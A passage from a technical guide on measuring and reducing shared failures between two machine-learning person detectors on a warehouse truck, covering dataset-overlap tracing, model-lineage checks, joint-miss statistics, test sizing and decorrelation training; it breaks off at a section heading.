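Software compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction. The engineer chooses the minimum similarity that counts as a match. Aubin and colleagues chose 0.75 for SSCD, the value at which its developers reported that 90% of matches were correct. They then inspected random pairs from similarity bands 0.05 wide. Pairs above 0.75 were consistently near-duplicates, with a few exceptions such as unrelated charts made from the same template. Pairs below it were related but distinct images, such as different frames from one series.

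Pizzi and colleagues define a copy strictly, as an image that comes from the same original picture, which excludes neighbouring frames of a video. For an independence claim, the truck's engineer should count those frames, because they show the same worker in the same posture. To include them, the engineer can lower the threshold, or group the images by camera, place and time before comparing them.

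A strict similarity threshold can miss most of the overlap between datasets. Ramos and colleagues altered 5,000 photographs and tested how many of the originals they could still find using CLIP embeddings. At 0.98, their threshold for identical images, they caught every unaltered copy but only 8% of the altered ones. At 0.95, their threshold for near-identical images, they caught 16% of the altered ones. Some of their alterations, such as inverted colours, are rare in practice, so they would probably catch a larger share of the copies in real datasets. They accepted these misses to keep false matches to about 2 in 10 million pairs or fewer. At that rate, comparing 50,000 images with 120,000 others, or 6 billion pairs, could still produce about 1,250 false matches.

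Newer detectors miss fewer copies. *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection* (2026) describes a search that first narrows a million images to 400 candidates. The shortlist contained 94.3% of the true copies in one set of images and 91.3% in a harder one, and later checks cannot recover the 6% to 9% left out.

An engineer can estimate how many matches the software missed by altering some known images, hiding them in the collection and counting how many it finds, as Ramos and colleagues did. Another way is to check a random sample of pairs just below the threshold by hand. Suppose 200,000 pairs have a similarity between 0.70 and 0.75, and 4 out of 200 randomly chosen ones turn out to be copies. The best estimate is then 4,000 missed matches in that band, though because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1,100 to 10,000.

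Barz and Denzler found the closest training image for each CIFAR test image, sorted the pairs by distance and had one person judge them in order until 20 consecutive pairs were clearly different. This stopping rule saves work but can miss duplicates. Even if one in twenty of those pairs were duplicates, a given run of 20 would have a 36% chance of containing none. They found that 3.25% of CIFAR-10's test images had duplicates in the training set, while another team had reported 8% for the same test set.

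### Measured duplication rates

The rates in the table come from Barz and Denzler, Ramos and colleagues, Aubin and colleagues, and Webster, Simon and colleagues (2023), in *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*. The MONET figure is calculated from the numbers of images removed.

| Images checked | Where the duplicates were | Share | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | CIFAR-10 | 3.25% | Network features and manual checks |
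| CIFAR-100 test images | CIFAR-100 | 10% | Network features and manual checks |
| Flickr30k | LAION-400M | 1.8% | CLIP embeddings |
| COCO test images | LAION-400M | 4.6% | CLIP embeddings |
| ImageNet test images | LAION-400M | 4.6% | CLIP embeddings |
| Open Images test images | LAION-400M | 10.7% | CLIP embeddings |
| LAION-2B | LAION-2B | About a third | Compressed CLIP embeddings |
| MONET's combined pool | The same pool | About 6% | Perceptual hashes, then SSCD |

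Ramos and colleagues, like Barz and Denzler, were looking for test images that had leaked into training data, which is a separate problem for anyone measuring shared errors. The other two teams were looking for duplicates within a single collection. Given the rates they found, a backbone trained on LAION was probably trained on some photographs from COCO and Open Images, whether or not the supplier used those datasets directly. The figures for LAION-400M are probably too low, because the thresholds miss many altered copies.

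The rates are not comparable because the methods and definitions differ. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) reports an extreme case in which, under one published definition of a near-duplicate, Tiny Images contains nearly 14 million duplicates of 10,000 CIFAR test images. But with a stricter procedure, the researchers removed 24,000 duplicates of CIFAR-10 test images and 60,000 of CIFAR-100 test images.

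### Comparison tools with a common origin

The software used to compare datasets can share training data or a backbone with the models under review. Pizzi and colleagues trained some versions of SSCD on ImageNet. Ramos and colleagues searched LAION with CLIP embeddings, although CLIP had also been used to filter LAION. Webster and colleagues report that 91% of the duplicates they flagged were correct, but they checked this with a stricter comparison of uncompressed CLIP features. If CLIP gives two different pictures very similar features, that check is unlikely to reveal the error.

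If a backbone produces nearly the same features for a kneeling worker and a wrapped pallet, a comparison tool built on that backbone may report the two photographs as duplicates. An engineer who then deletes one of each pair could delete the photograph of the worker, which both of the truck's detectors need.

Perceptual hashes offer some protection because they don't use a trained network. A second embedding with a different origin also helps, because networks fail on different alterations. In tests by Ramos and colleagues, CLIP performed well on crops and mirror images, while DINOv2 was best with changed colours and weak on crops. Pairs on which the tools disagree are the best ones for people to check first.

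### When suppliers do not disclose their data

A supplier may keep its images secret, or may not know what data its backbone was trained on. The engineer can still request a signed declaration with "yes", "no" or "unknown" for each well-known dataset, backbone, filter and labelling model. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) lists fields that such a record could include, such as the data's source and whether the data are real or synthetic. Another field covers the model's pretraining history, but only "if applicable and available". A blank could mean either that there was no pretraining or that nobody knows, so the declaration should include separate questions about whether the model was pretrained and whether its pretraining history is known.

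An AI bill of materials lists the same information in a form that software can read. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for listing software components, have fields for models and datasets. A program can compare two suppliers' lists in seconds, but it will find only the links that somebody has recorded. If one bill lists COCO and the other lists LVIS without recording that LVIS took its photographs from COCO, the program will report no overlap.

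A provenance graph shows each dataset or model as a point, with arrows to everything that developers built from it. Wang and colleagues propose a shared repository of such records and had published more than 50 when their paper appeared. Companies can keep some records private and merge them with the public ones. Two rival suppliers could each show their private records to the assessor, who would merge them and search for common ancestors without revealing either supplier's data to the other. If someone later discovers a fault in a public backbone, the graph shows every detector that descends from it.

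All these records depend on what the supplier reports. An engineer or assessor who can obtain the weights can check them independently using the method of Horwitz and colleagues. Fine-tuning usually changes a network's weights only a little, so the weights of related models are closer together than those of unrelated ones. The software measures the distance between each pair of models layer by layer and groups the models into families.

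The software uses kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few weights lie far from the average, to work out which model is the parent. Kurtosis rises during pretraining and falls during fine-tuning. The software then chooses the family tree that best fits the distances and directions.

Horwitz and colleagues tested this on sets of 105 models, each set descended from five public backbones with the same architecture. The error rates below are the share of parent-child links that the software got wrong, including links that joined the right two models but reversed parent and child. LoRA fine-tunes a model by freezing its original weights and training a small correction added to each layer.

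| How developers fine-tuned the models | Wrong links |
|---|---|
| All weights | 6% |
| LoRA, corrections of varying size | 0% |
| LoRA, corrections of one size | 4% |
| A mixture of full fine-tuning and LoRA | 17% |

The truck's engineer has an easier question to answer, because it doesn't matter which detector is the ancestor. The software sorted the models in these sets into families without error, but the researchers had given it the number of families, which an engineer with two detectors doesn't know. They also assumed that each model's training stage was known, which matters for working out which model descends from which. The engineer can instead compare each detector's backbone with every public backbone of the same architecture and look for an unusually small distance. The method also tolerates compression fairly well, as removing 90% of the weights lowered its accuracy by only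 4%.

A match is strong evidence of a common backbone, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the backbones differ. A supplier could disguise a backbone by reordering its internal units, which leaves the outputs unchanged but defeats a simple weight-by-weight comparison. A distilled student has its own weights, which may not resemble its teacher's at all. The method also doesn't detect shared training images. The five backbones that Horwitz and colleagues call unrelated do have unrelated weights, but all five were trained on ImageNet images.

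### Why a percentage of shared images does not predict error correlation

A single figure for the whole trace, such as "the detectors share 5% of their images", is ambiguous unless the assessor states which dataset it is a percentage of. If one supplier has 100,000 images, the other has a million, and 50,000 appear in both sets, the overlap is 50% of the first set and 5% of the second. Both percentages can also change greatly with the definition of a near-duplicate, as the counts for Tiny Images show.

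Many of the counted images may also have little effect on training. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* cites work in which researchers removed duplicates and very similar images, up to half of LAION-400M, without making the trained model worse. Two suppliers could therefore remove millions of shared images, report a much smaller overlap and still end up with almost the same detectors.

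Labels matter as well as images. Ramos and colleagues looked at ImageNet test photographs with near-identical copies in the training set. A standard network got 96% right when the copy had the same label, but only 31% when the labels differed. Conflicting labels on the same training photographs may therefore push two models towards different answers. Li and colleagues found that even models trained on identical images can have weakly correlated errors.

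Above all, a percentage doesn't show which kinds of people are missing from the images. Two suppliers' models with no training photographs in common will both have trouble with the kneeling worker if neither was trained on pictures of anyone kneeling. Once the trace has identified a shared dataset, the engineer can count the kneeling people in it.

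## Measuring error dependence on a common test set

Tracing the suppliers' data gives the truck's engineer a list of likely shared blind spots. To find out how often the two detectors miss the same people, the engineer has to run both on the same scenes and compare their outputs person by person.

### Running both detectors on the same people

Before the test, the engineer fixes the versions of both detectors and the score thresholds they will use on the truck, since changing a threshold changes which objects a detector misses. The safest test images are new ones, recorded after both suppliers have finished training, in the kind of warehouse where the truck will work. Neither supplier should see them before the test or tune a detector on them.

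Geirhos and colleagues require identical inputs to measure shared errors, though their order doesn't matter. This is harder on the truck because each detector has its own camera. Giving both detectors images from the same camera would be simpler but would hide real differences, such as a rack that blocks only one camera's view. A more realistic test captures images from both cameras at the same moment and gives each detector the image from its own camera. Annotators then label both views and note which boxes show the same person.

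Labelling only one camera's view can create false errors in the others. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, mounted five cameras on a simulated car and scored every view against the objects visible from the central camera. One detector scored 0.522 out of 1 with the central camera, about 0.39 with cameras 0.3 metres to either side, and between 0.21 and 0.24 at 0.6 metres. Nagao and Machida attribute the drop to objects that were displaced or hidden in the offset views. A correct box in an offset view can count as a miss just because the object appears in a different position in the central view.

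Software then matches each detection to a labelled person. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area where the detected and labelled boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Nagao and Machida set the threshold at 0.5, which may be too strict for the truck. If a worker stands behind pallets and both detectors box only the visible 45% of a full-length label, the software records a joint miss, even though the truck would have braked. It makes more sense to count a person as detected if the output would have stopped the truck in time. Each box should match only one person, so that one detection cannot count for two workers standing together.

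The engineer records whether each detector missed the person, along with the lighting, the person's posture and how much of the body was hidden. In video, the natural unit is an encounter, which starts when a person becomes visible in the truck's path and ends when it is too late to brake. If the monitor is an input monitor rather than a second detector, the engineer records whether it raised an alarm.

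### The truck's results

Suppose the test covers 100,000 people, each from a separate encounter. These counts are invented.

| | Monitor detects | Monitor misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary model detects | 99,820 | 80 | 99,900 |
| Primary model misses | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 99,880 | 120 | 100,000 |

The monitor misses 0.12% of people overall. If its failures were independent of the primary model's, it would miss an average of 0.12 of the 100 people the primary model missed. It misses 40, more than 300 times as many.

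The error correlation follows from the formula for unequal miss rates:

ρ = (0.0004 − 0.001 × 0.0012) / √(0.001 × 0.999 × 0.0012 × 0.9988) ≈ 0.36

The joint miss rate is 40 per 100,000 people, four times the truck's SIL 2 allowance of 10. The 95% confidence interval is about 29 to 54, so even the lower end is nearly three times the allowance. The monitor is still worth having because it reduces the number of undetected people from 100 to 40. But it misses 40% of the people it is meant to catch, with a confidence interval of about 30% to 50%.

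### Results by condition

The engineer then divides the same people by condition. Anyone who fits more than one condition goes in the lowest row that applies.

| Condition | People | Primary model misses | Monitor misses | Both miss | Joint misses expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, visible, well lit | 97,000 | 30 | 45 | 2 | 0.01 |
| Dark aisle | 1,500 | 20 | 25 | 5 | 0.33 |
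| Partly hidden | 1,300 | 20 | 20 | 8 | 0.31 |
| Kneeling or crouching | 200 | 30 | 30 | 25 | 4.5 |

People who kneel or crouch make up 0.2% of the test set but 25 of the 40 joint misses. The monitor catches 28 of the 30 upright, well-lit people whom the primary model misses, but only 5 of the 30 who are kneeling or crouching. The monitor's overall miss rate of 40% on people the primary model misses does not show this difference.

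The last column adds up to about 5, compared with 0.12 for the undivided data. Differences in difficulty between these four conditions therefore explain about 5 of the 40 joint misses. The other 35 could come from the common origin or from finer differences in difficulty, such as a hooded coat that makes some kneeling workers harder to detect than others. The engineer can look for a pattern in the 40 images and run a comparison detector with a different origin on the same people.

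In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared programs written by AI systems, not vision models. They also divided their tests, because their calculation of expected overlap treats every test as equally likely to cause a failure. About 66% of program pairs shared significantly more failures than independence predicts on ordinary tests, compared with about 72% on tests at the limits of what the program had to handle.

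Dividing the results by condition also lets the engineer adjust them for another site. In a warehouse where 1% of the people in the truck's path are kneeling or crouching, and the other conditions keep their relative shares, the same detectors would both miss about 140 people in 100,000. That estimate depends heavily on the 200 kneeling or crouching people in the test. Both detectors missed 12.5% of them, with a confidence interval of about 8% to 18%, so it would be worth staging more of these encounters. The engineer can include many rare cases in a test, as long as they use each condition's real frequency to calculate the overall rate.

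### Correlation, kappa and φK

The κ that Geirhos and colleagues used is Cohen's kappa, which they call error consistency. It starts with the share of cases in which both models are right or both are wrong (c_obs) and subtracts the share expected if their errors were independent (c_exp):

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The truck's detectors agree on 99.86% of people, and would agree on 99.78% if their errors were independent. Although the difference is small, κ is 0.36, almost the same as ρ.

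When the two miss rates differ, κ is closer to zero than ρ. For the useless monitor, which misses everyone the primary model misses and ten times as many people in total, ρ is 0.31 and κ is 0.18. Geirhos and colleagues prefer κ because statisticians consider correlation a poor measure of agreement. That is a good reason for their purpose, which was to find out whether two systems work alike. But a safety engineer needs to know how often both systems fail, and ρ appears directly in the formula for that rate.

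φK, which Li and colleagues used for image classifiers, comes from Baak, Koopman and colleagues (2018), in *A new correlation coefficient between categorical, ordinal and interval variables*. They designed it to compare variables of different kinds, such as a car's colour and its mileage. Software first calculates χ², a measure of how far a table of counts departs from independence. It then finds the correlation between two bell-shaped variables that would produce the same χ², after a correction for noise.

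For two yes/no variables and a large sample, this definition reduces to approximately φK = |sin(πρ/2)|. The truck's ρ of 0.36 therefore corresponds to a φK of 0.54, and a φK of 0.7 to a ρ of about 0.49. An assessor who compares one supplier's φK with another's ρ could rank the pairs in the wrong order.

The noise correction sets φK to zero when χ² is too small. With the 500 test images Li and colleagues used, this happens whenever ρ is below about 0.045. For two detectors that each miss 1 person in 1,000, a ρ of 0.045 would make joint misses 46 times as common as independence predicts. Li and colleagues chose φK because Pearson's coefficient can fail to detect non-linear relationships, but this isn't a problem for two yes/no variables, because the two miss rates and ρ determine every proportion in the table.

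### Tests of statistical significance

A significance test checks only whether chance could explain the number of shared failures. Nogueira and colleagues calculate the number expected under independence, E = F₁F₂/T, where F₁ and F₂ are the two models' failure counts and T is the number of test cases. They subtract E from the observed number and divide by the standard deviation expected under independence. The result, Z, is about 115 for the truck.

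Z equals ρ√(T − 1), so it grows with the size of the test. A million-person test with the same proportions would give a Z of about 364, even though the detectors would be no more dangerous. Gottschalk and colleagues likewise rejected independence for every pair of networks in their main comparison, which shows that the errors were related but not how much protection remained.

Rare misses also make the standard approximations unreliable. Baak and colleagues cite a rule from the statistician William Cochran that a χ² test on a two-by-two table needs at least 5 expected cases in every cell. The truck's table has 0.12 expected cases in one cell, and reaching 5 would take more than 4 million people. If the detectors had shared one miss, Z would be about 2.5, which normally counts as strong evidence against independence. But the exact probability under independence is 11% for at least one joint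 miss and 0.7% for at least two. The engineer should use the exact calculation when counts are this low.

### Coverage and certainty for object detectors

Most of these measures came from tasks with one answer per case, but a detector may have to find several objects in one image. In an example from Nagao and Machida, two detectors process an image with a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Older measures that count a detector as correct only if it gets everything in the image right give this pair a score of zero, because neither detector did.

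Nagao and Machida propose two measures that work object by object. For each image, they take all the objects that either detector was right or wrong about, including false alarms. *Coverage* is 1 minus the average share of these objects that every detector gets wrong. *Certainty* is 1 minus the average share that at least one detector gets wrong. In the example, coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. They argue that the reliability of the combined detectors must lie between these two values, however a designer combines their outputs.

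One study tested seven detectors in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, using 2,000 images from the central camera. Coverage ranged from 0.842 to 0.929 for the 21 pairs and from 0.863 to 0.947 for the 35 groups of three. Pairs with different architectures generally did better than pairs from YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, but not always. SSD was in both the best pair (with FCOS) and the worst (with YOLOv5n), so the engineer still has to test the actual pair.

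The two measures also give a rough estimate of ρ if we assume that both detectors in a pair are wrong equally often. The estimate is about 0.2 for FCOS and SSD, 0.6 for SSD and YOLOv5n, and 0.7 for YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n. These estimates shouldn't be used to estimate the truck's ρ, because they count false alarms as errors and come from detectors that were wrong on roughly a fifth of the objects.

Coverage can also rise without either detector finding anyone new, which is a more serious weakness for a safety claim. If one detector also reports a shadow as a person, the example image is counted as having four objects instead of three. Neither detector has found the dog, but coverage rises from 2/3 to 3/4 because the other detector correctly ignored the shadow. Images with no objects and no false alarms count as perfect, so adding footage of empty aisles raises coverage too. Averaging by image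 also gives a lone worker more weight than a worker in a group. The truck's engineer can avoid all three problems by counting only people and pooling them across images.

### Choosing the measure for a safety claim

| Measure | Truck's result | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Joint miss rate | 40 in 100,000 | 0.12 in 100,000 |
| Monitor's miss rate on people the primary model misses | 40% | 0.12% |
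| ρ | 0.36 | 0 |
| κ | 0.36 | 0 |
| φK | 0.54 | 0 |
| Coverage, people only | 99.96% | 99.9999% |
| Certainty, people only | 99.82% | 99.78% |

The joint miss rate matters most, because the assessor can compare it directly with the truck's allowance. Coverage of people contains the same information, but the difference between 99.96% and 99.9999% is easy to overlook. The monitor's conditional miss rate, which is its miss rate on the primary model's misses, shows how much protection the monitor adds. It should always appear alongside the monitor's false-alarm rate, because a monitor that constantly stopped the truck would have a conditional miss rate of zero. ρ is useful for calculations and for comparing pairs with similar miss rates.

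### How many people the test needs

The engineer might hope to test each detector separately, show that ρ is close to zero, and multiply the two miss rates. Gottschalk and colleagues show that this saves almost nothing. Suppose each detector misses 1 person in 1,000 and the target is one joint miss in a million. Multiplication gives roughly the right answer only if ρ is no larger than about 0.001. If the true ρ is zero, the number of test cases needed to show this is approximately

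N = z² / p_tol

where p_tol is the tolerable joint failure rate and z depends on the required confidence. The formula in the paper is two-sided, which at the 5% level makes z² equal to 3.84 and N about 3.8 million. Gottschalk and colleagues quote 2.706, the one-sided value, which gives about 2.7 million. The one-sided value suits the purpose better, because only a positive correlation is dangerous, but the two do not match. Either way, proving that ρ is low enough takes about as much data as testing the complete system.

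Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that estimates of ρ follow a bell curve. Among 3 million people, independent detectors would both miss about 3 on average, and detectors with a ρ of 0.001 would both miss about 6. A test that relies on distinguishing 3 joint misses from 6 will often give the wrong result.

Ignoring ρ and counting joint misses is simpler. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when n = 3.0/p. A test of about 3 million independent cases without a joint miss therefore supports a rate below 1 in a million at 95% confidence. The truck's allowance is 1 in 10,000, so about 30,000 people with no joint misses are enough. If one person enters the truck's path every 100 hours, that would take 3 million hours of normal operation, so the engineer needs staged encounters or footage from places where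 people cross the camera's view more often.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that ISO 21448 uses the same formula to set the test distance for an emergency braking system. It adds that a single failure ends such a test, and that the developers may not keep driving until the average looks better, because that would increase the chance of approving an unsafe system. If the failure is serious enough, they must modify the system and start a new test.

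A test that allows no joint misses also rejects many acceptable systems. A pair of detectors with half the allowed joint miss rate would pass the 30,000-person test only 22% of the time, and a pair with a tenth of the allowed rate would pass 74% of the time. A longer test can allow a few joint misses, as long as the engineer sets the limit in advance. The same confidence requires about 47,000 people if the limit is one joint miss, or 63,000 if it is two.

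Another option in ISO 21448, which Betschinske and colleagues also describe, is to divide a rate into factors and estimate them separately. The engineer could measure how often the primary model misses people, then collect more of its misses from older recordings and run the monitor on those. Multiplying two upper limits that each have 97.5% confidence gives an upper limit on the joint miss rate with at least 95% confidence. With only the truck's table, this method gives an upper limit of about 61 joint misses per 100,000 people, compared with 52 from counting them directly. It is therefore worthwhile only if the extra examples are easy to find.

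### How the measurement can go wrong

The most misleading shortcut is to label only the images on which the detectors disagree. This saves a lot of work, since the truck's detectors disagree about only 140 of the 100,000 people, but it removes all 40 joint misses from the results, so the monitor appears to catch everyone the primary model misses. A related mistake is to use a person detector to select test images so that annotators don't have to look at empty aisles. If that detector shares an origin with the other two, it may also miss the kneeling worker and discard the image.

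Wrong labels can also exaggerate dependence. If an annotator labels a coat on a hook as a person and both detectors correctly ignore it, the software records a joint miss. Suppose two independent detectors have the truck's miss rates and 1 label in 10,000 is wrong in this way. The test then shows about 10 joint misses instead of 0.12, and ρ appears to be about 0.08. Someone should therefore recheck every joint miss. That check cannot find people the annotators overlooked, so the engineer also needs some staged scenes with a known number of people. A simulator such as CARLA supplies exact labels, but its images may differ from real ones in ways that affect the detectors.

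Test images that also appear in a detector's training data make the detector look better than it is. Suppose half the people in the test set appear in images that both detectors were trained on, and both detectors find all of them. The measured joint miss rate is then half its true value, while the monitor's conditional miss rate stays at 40%. If only the monitor was trained on those images, its measured conditional miss rate falls to 20%, half the true rate. Searching for duplicates reduces this risk, and testing on new recordings avoids it.

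In video, consecutive frames are nearly the same test case. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that images a car takes less than a metre apart are highly correlated, and that those taken more than 10 metres apart have little in common. If the truck's engineer had counted each frame as a separate person, all 40 joint misses could have come from one kneeling worker filmed for two seconds at 20 frames a second. At that rate, 3 million frames is about 42 hours of video, which contains far fewer than 3 million independent cases.

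Counting encounters solves most of this problem, but the same worker may appear in hundreds of encounters. The engineer can allow for this with the bootstrap, in which software repeatedly draws workers at random from the test, with all their encounters, and recalculates the joint miss rate each time. The spread of the results shows how much the estimate depends on a few individuals.

A test can omit rare conditions entirely. Betschinske and colleagues stress that the stopping formula holds only if the test sufficiently covers the relevant situations, including hazardous ones that nobody has identified yet. Without the 200 people kneeling or crouching, the truck's test would still include 99,800 people, but ρ would fall from 0.36 to 0.19 and the joint miss rate from 40 to 15 in 100,000.

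## Making two learned models less dependent

In the joint test, the truck's two detectors missed the same 40 people in 100,000, but the allowance is 10. To reduce joint misses, the suppliers can change the training images, the labels, the backbone, the monitor's task or the way the networks learn. The engineer should judge each change by the joint misses that remain, because even a useless monitor can have a low ρ. A monitor that ignored its camera and reported a person at random half the time would have a ρ of zero, but its false alarms would almost always keep the truck stopped.

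Removing all 25 joint misses among kneeling or crouching people would still leave 15, so the suppliers also have to reduce the joint misses in dark aisles and among partly hidden people.

### Separate photographs and labels

This remedy is most thorough when each supplier films its own people in its own warehouses. When Gottschalk and colleagues instead divided one collection between two networks, ρ fell, but the networks were wrong together at least as often because each was less accurate. Suppliers can avoid that loss of accuracy by collecting new images, but they have to pay to film and label them.

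Targeted photographs are much cheaper. The engineer looks up the conditions in which both detectors fail, and a supplier stages a few thousand scenes of people kneeling, crouching behind racks or standing in dim aisles. At the lowest rate that Gottschalk and colleagues assumed, labelling 5,000 of these photographs would cost about €3,900. Wang and Russakovsky found that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data can correct inherited biases. This supports the approach, although they tested models one at a time and did not measure shared errors.

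Starting with the monitor makes sense because joint misses can never exceed the monitor's own misses. Each detector missed 30 of the 200 kneeling or crouching people. If training on new photographs cuts the monitor's misses in that group to 6, the two detectors can share at most 6 misses there, whatever the primary model does, and total joint misses fall from 40 to at most 21. Then training the primary model on the same photographs would probably improve it, but both detectors might still miss the same 6 people. Giving each supplier different photographs of the same postures should lower that risk, though by how much is unknown.

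The suppliers can also use different labelling teams and give them different rules. Suppose the annotators of the public photographs were told to skip anyone more than half hidden. If a second team relabels the photographs and includes these people, the monitor learns from examples that the primary model was trained to treat as background. This needs no new filming, but it can only correct errors that come from the labels, and two careful teams may still overlook the same worker in a shadow. None of the experiments described so far changed only the labelling rules, so the expected benefit rests on engineering judgement. The test images need a separate labelling rule, based on who is in danger, or one detector will look worse just because it learned a different definition of a person.

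### A different backbone, or none

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers shared the fewest errors when they differed in both pretraining data and training objective. The truck's suppliers should therefore try to make the primary model and the monitor differ in both. If the primary model's backbone learned from ImageNet labels, the monitor's could have learned from captioned web images, or from unlabelled images by a self-supervised method, which trains a network on tasks generated automatically from the images. The engineer still has to trace both backbones' training data, because the filter or reference set used to select one backbone's images can link it to the other.

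Comparing the features of candidate backbones is a quick first check because it requires no fine-tuning, but the result depends on the images used. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* reports that rankings of model pairs by similarity carried over between datasets more reliably for self-supervised models than for image-text models or classifiers trained on labels. Moderately similar pairs varied most. The check can rule out nearly identical backbones, but it can't show that two detectors will miss different people.

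Changing the monitor's backbone may make it less accurate overall, but can still be worthwhile if it then shares fewer misses with the primary model. The present monitor misses 120 people in 100,000, including 40 of the 100 the primary model misses. A monitor with another backbone might miss 300 people but only 8 of those 100. Its supplier's own test report would show 2.5 times as many misses, but the truck's joint misses would fall from 40 to 8, which would meet its allowance.

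A supplier could also train from random starting weights instead of a public backbone. This removes pretrained weights as a common origin, but the supplier then needs far more images to reach the same accuracy, and any shared fine-tuning data is still shared. The small networks that Gottschalk and colleagues compared in pairs had no pretrained backbone, but their errors were strongly correlated, so the lack of a shared backbone is not good evidence that two models are nearly independent.

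### A different task for the monitor

Two person detectors can both misclassify a kneeling worker as wrapped goods. A monitor that detects open floor avoids this particular error. In free-space segmentation, a network labels each pixel as floor or something else, and the truck brakes if its path is no longer clear. The truck brakes even if the network cannot distinguish the worker from a pallet, because neither is floor.

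Such a monitor may classify a person in a grey coat lying on grey concrete as floor. A person detector with the same backbone could miss that person too, so the supplier should change the backbone as well as the task. The monitor will also stop the truck for a sheet of dropped cardboard. The hardest practical problem is that the truck has to drive up to pallets to collect them, so the engineer needs a rule that relaxes the monitor at collection points, where people also kneel. There is a good engineering argument for free-space segmentation, but no measured joint miss rate for a person detector and a floor monitor is known.

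A monitor can instead learn to predict when the primary model will miss someone. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built one for the YOLOv8 detector. For each image, it takes YOLOv8's features at three scales and those of DINO, a self-supervised backbone. Both networks stay frozen, while a newly trained part merges the YOLOv8 features, combines them with DINO's, and reduces each side to a vector of 64 numbers. The monitor raises an alarm if the two vectors point in sufficiently different directions. During training, an image counted as unsafe if YOLOv8 had missed at least one person in it.

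With the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the COCO images that the new monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all the test images. With three older methods that use only the detector's own features, the figure was about 65%. The advantage shrank on six sets of unusual images, such as cartoons, tattoos and bad weather, where the average was 34.2% with the new monitor and 32.8% with the best of the three older methods. On sketches, two of the older methods did better than the new monitor.

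The gain on COCO may also overstate the benefit for the truck. One missed person makes an image unsafe, so crowded images are much more likely to be unsafe than images of one worker. The monitor can therefore raise the percentage partly by rejecting crowded images.

This design adds a second backbone, but the monitor isn't a separate channel because it depends on the primary model's features and learned from COCO photographs and labels also used to train YOLOv8. If COCO's annotators left a person unlabelled, training did not count that person as missed. The supplier would also have to retrain the monitor after every change to the primary model. The monitor could reasonably serve as an extra warning inside the primary channel, with a separate monitor behind it.

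### Training against correlation

Developers can also train two networks together and penalise them for making the same mistake. Gottschalk and colleagues added the following term to the usual training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

J = −(1/M) Σ [w₁ log(1 − p₂(a₁)) + w₂ log(1 − p₁(a₂))]

The sum runs over M training images. For each image, a₁ is the first network's answer, w₁ is 1 if that answer is wrong and 0 otherwise, and p₂(a₁) is the probability the second network gives to the same answer. The other half swaps the networks' roles. The developers multiply J by a weight λ, which sets how much the penalty counts relative to ordinary accuracy.

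Suppose the first network reads a Q as an O. The penalty on the second network is −log(0.1), or about 2.3, if it gives O a probability of 0.9, but only about 0.1 if it gives O a probability of 0.1. The second network can avoid this penalty by reading the letter as a G, which is also wrong, although the usual loss still favours Q.

A person detector can only report "person" or "no person". If the primary model wrongly reports "no person", the monitor can avoid repeating the mistake only by reporting "person", so the penalty J equals the usual loss for that example. Adding J therefore has the same effect as counting each person the primary model misses 1 + λ times in the monitor's training, or 8.5 times when λ = 7.5. The monitor's supplier can apply this weighting alone, without joint training, if it has a list of the primary model's misses.

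For a pair of networks trained on handwritten letters, a moderate penalty (λ = 7.5) gave a ρ of around 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the pair's combined answer by almost one percentage point from about 93.5%. At λ = 200, ρ fell below 0.3, but the average accuracy of the individual networks dropped from over 91% to roughly 72%.

Gottschalk and colleagues then trained groups of five networks and averaged the results over 30 runs. The individual accuracies in the table are averages over the five networks.

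| Training | Mean ρ | Individual accuracy | At least one network right | All five right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each network alone | 0.67 | 91% | 96% | 85% |
| Together, λ = 1 | 0.65 | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| Together, λ = 10 | 0.53 | 88% | 97% | 76% |
| Together, λ = 100 | 0.43 | 63% | 93% | 30% |

The truck brakes if either detector reports a person, so its rule corresponds to the column for at least one network being right. The best weight reduced the cases in which all five networks failed from about 4% to 3%. If five networks, each with 91% accuracy, failed independently, all five would fail in about 6 cases per million.

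According to the paper, special loss functions can reduce the mean correlation ρ among five networks to zero, but the networks become less accurate. The share of images on which at least one network was right peaked at a mean ρ of about 0.4 and fell at lower correlations. The mean can also hide pairs of networks that often fail together. At λ = 100, one network kept its 91% accuracy while another fell to 39%. The accurate network shared comparatively few errors with the rest, but the weaker ones often failed on the same images.

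On the letters, the penalty made no difference to the most confident errors, where a second network would help most. With λ = 7.5, ρ stayed at 1.0 in the most confident eighth of the images and fell from 0.44 to 0.07 in the least confident eighth. The penalty helped more on the CIFAR-10 pictures, where ρ fell from 1.0, 0.99 and 0.94 to 0.89, 0.76 and 0.63 in the three most confident groups.

The researchers also tried other losses. Those that forced the outputs to be anti-correlated or the output probabilities to be independent made training uncontrollable. Another, which penalised the correlation of errors directly, produced negative correlations but improved the group's accuracy less than J did. Negative correlation learning, an older technique for groups of networks, penalises members whose outputs deviate from the group's average in the same direction. It therefore acts on every training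 example, whereas J acts only where a network is wrong. No comparison of the two on person detectors is known.

When detectors are accurate, J has few errors to use. The letter networks were wrong on about 9% of test images, but each of the truck's detectors misses only about 1 person in 1,000. Among 100,000 people in the training images, the primary model might miss 100, or fewer if it has already learned those images well. The supplier would do better to collect more photographs of similar cases than to count the same few people many times.

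### Choosing a monitor from many candidates

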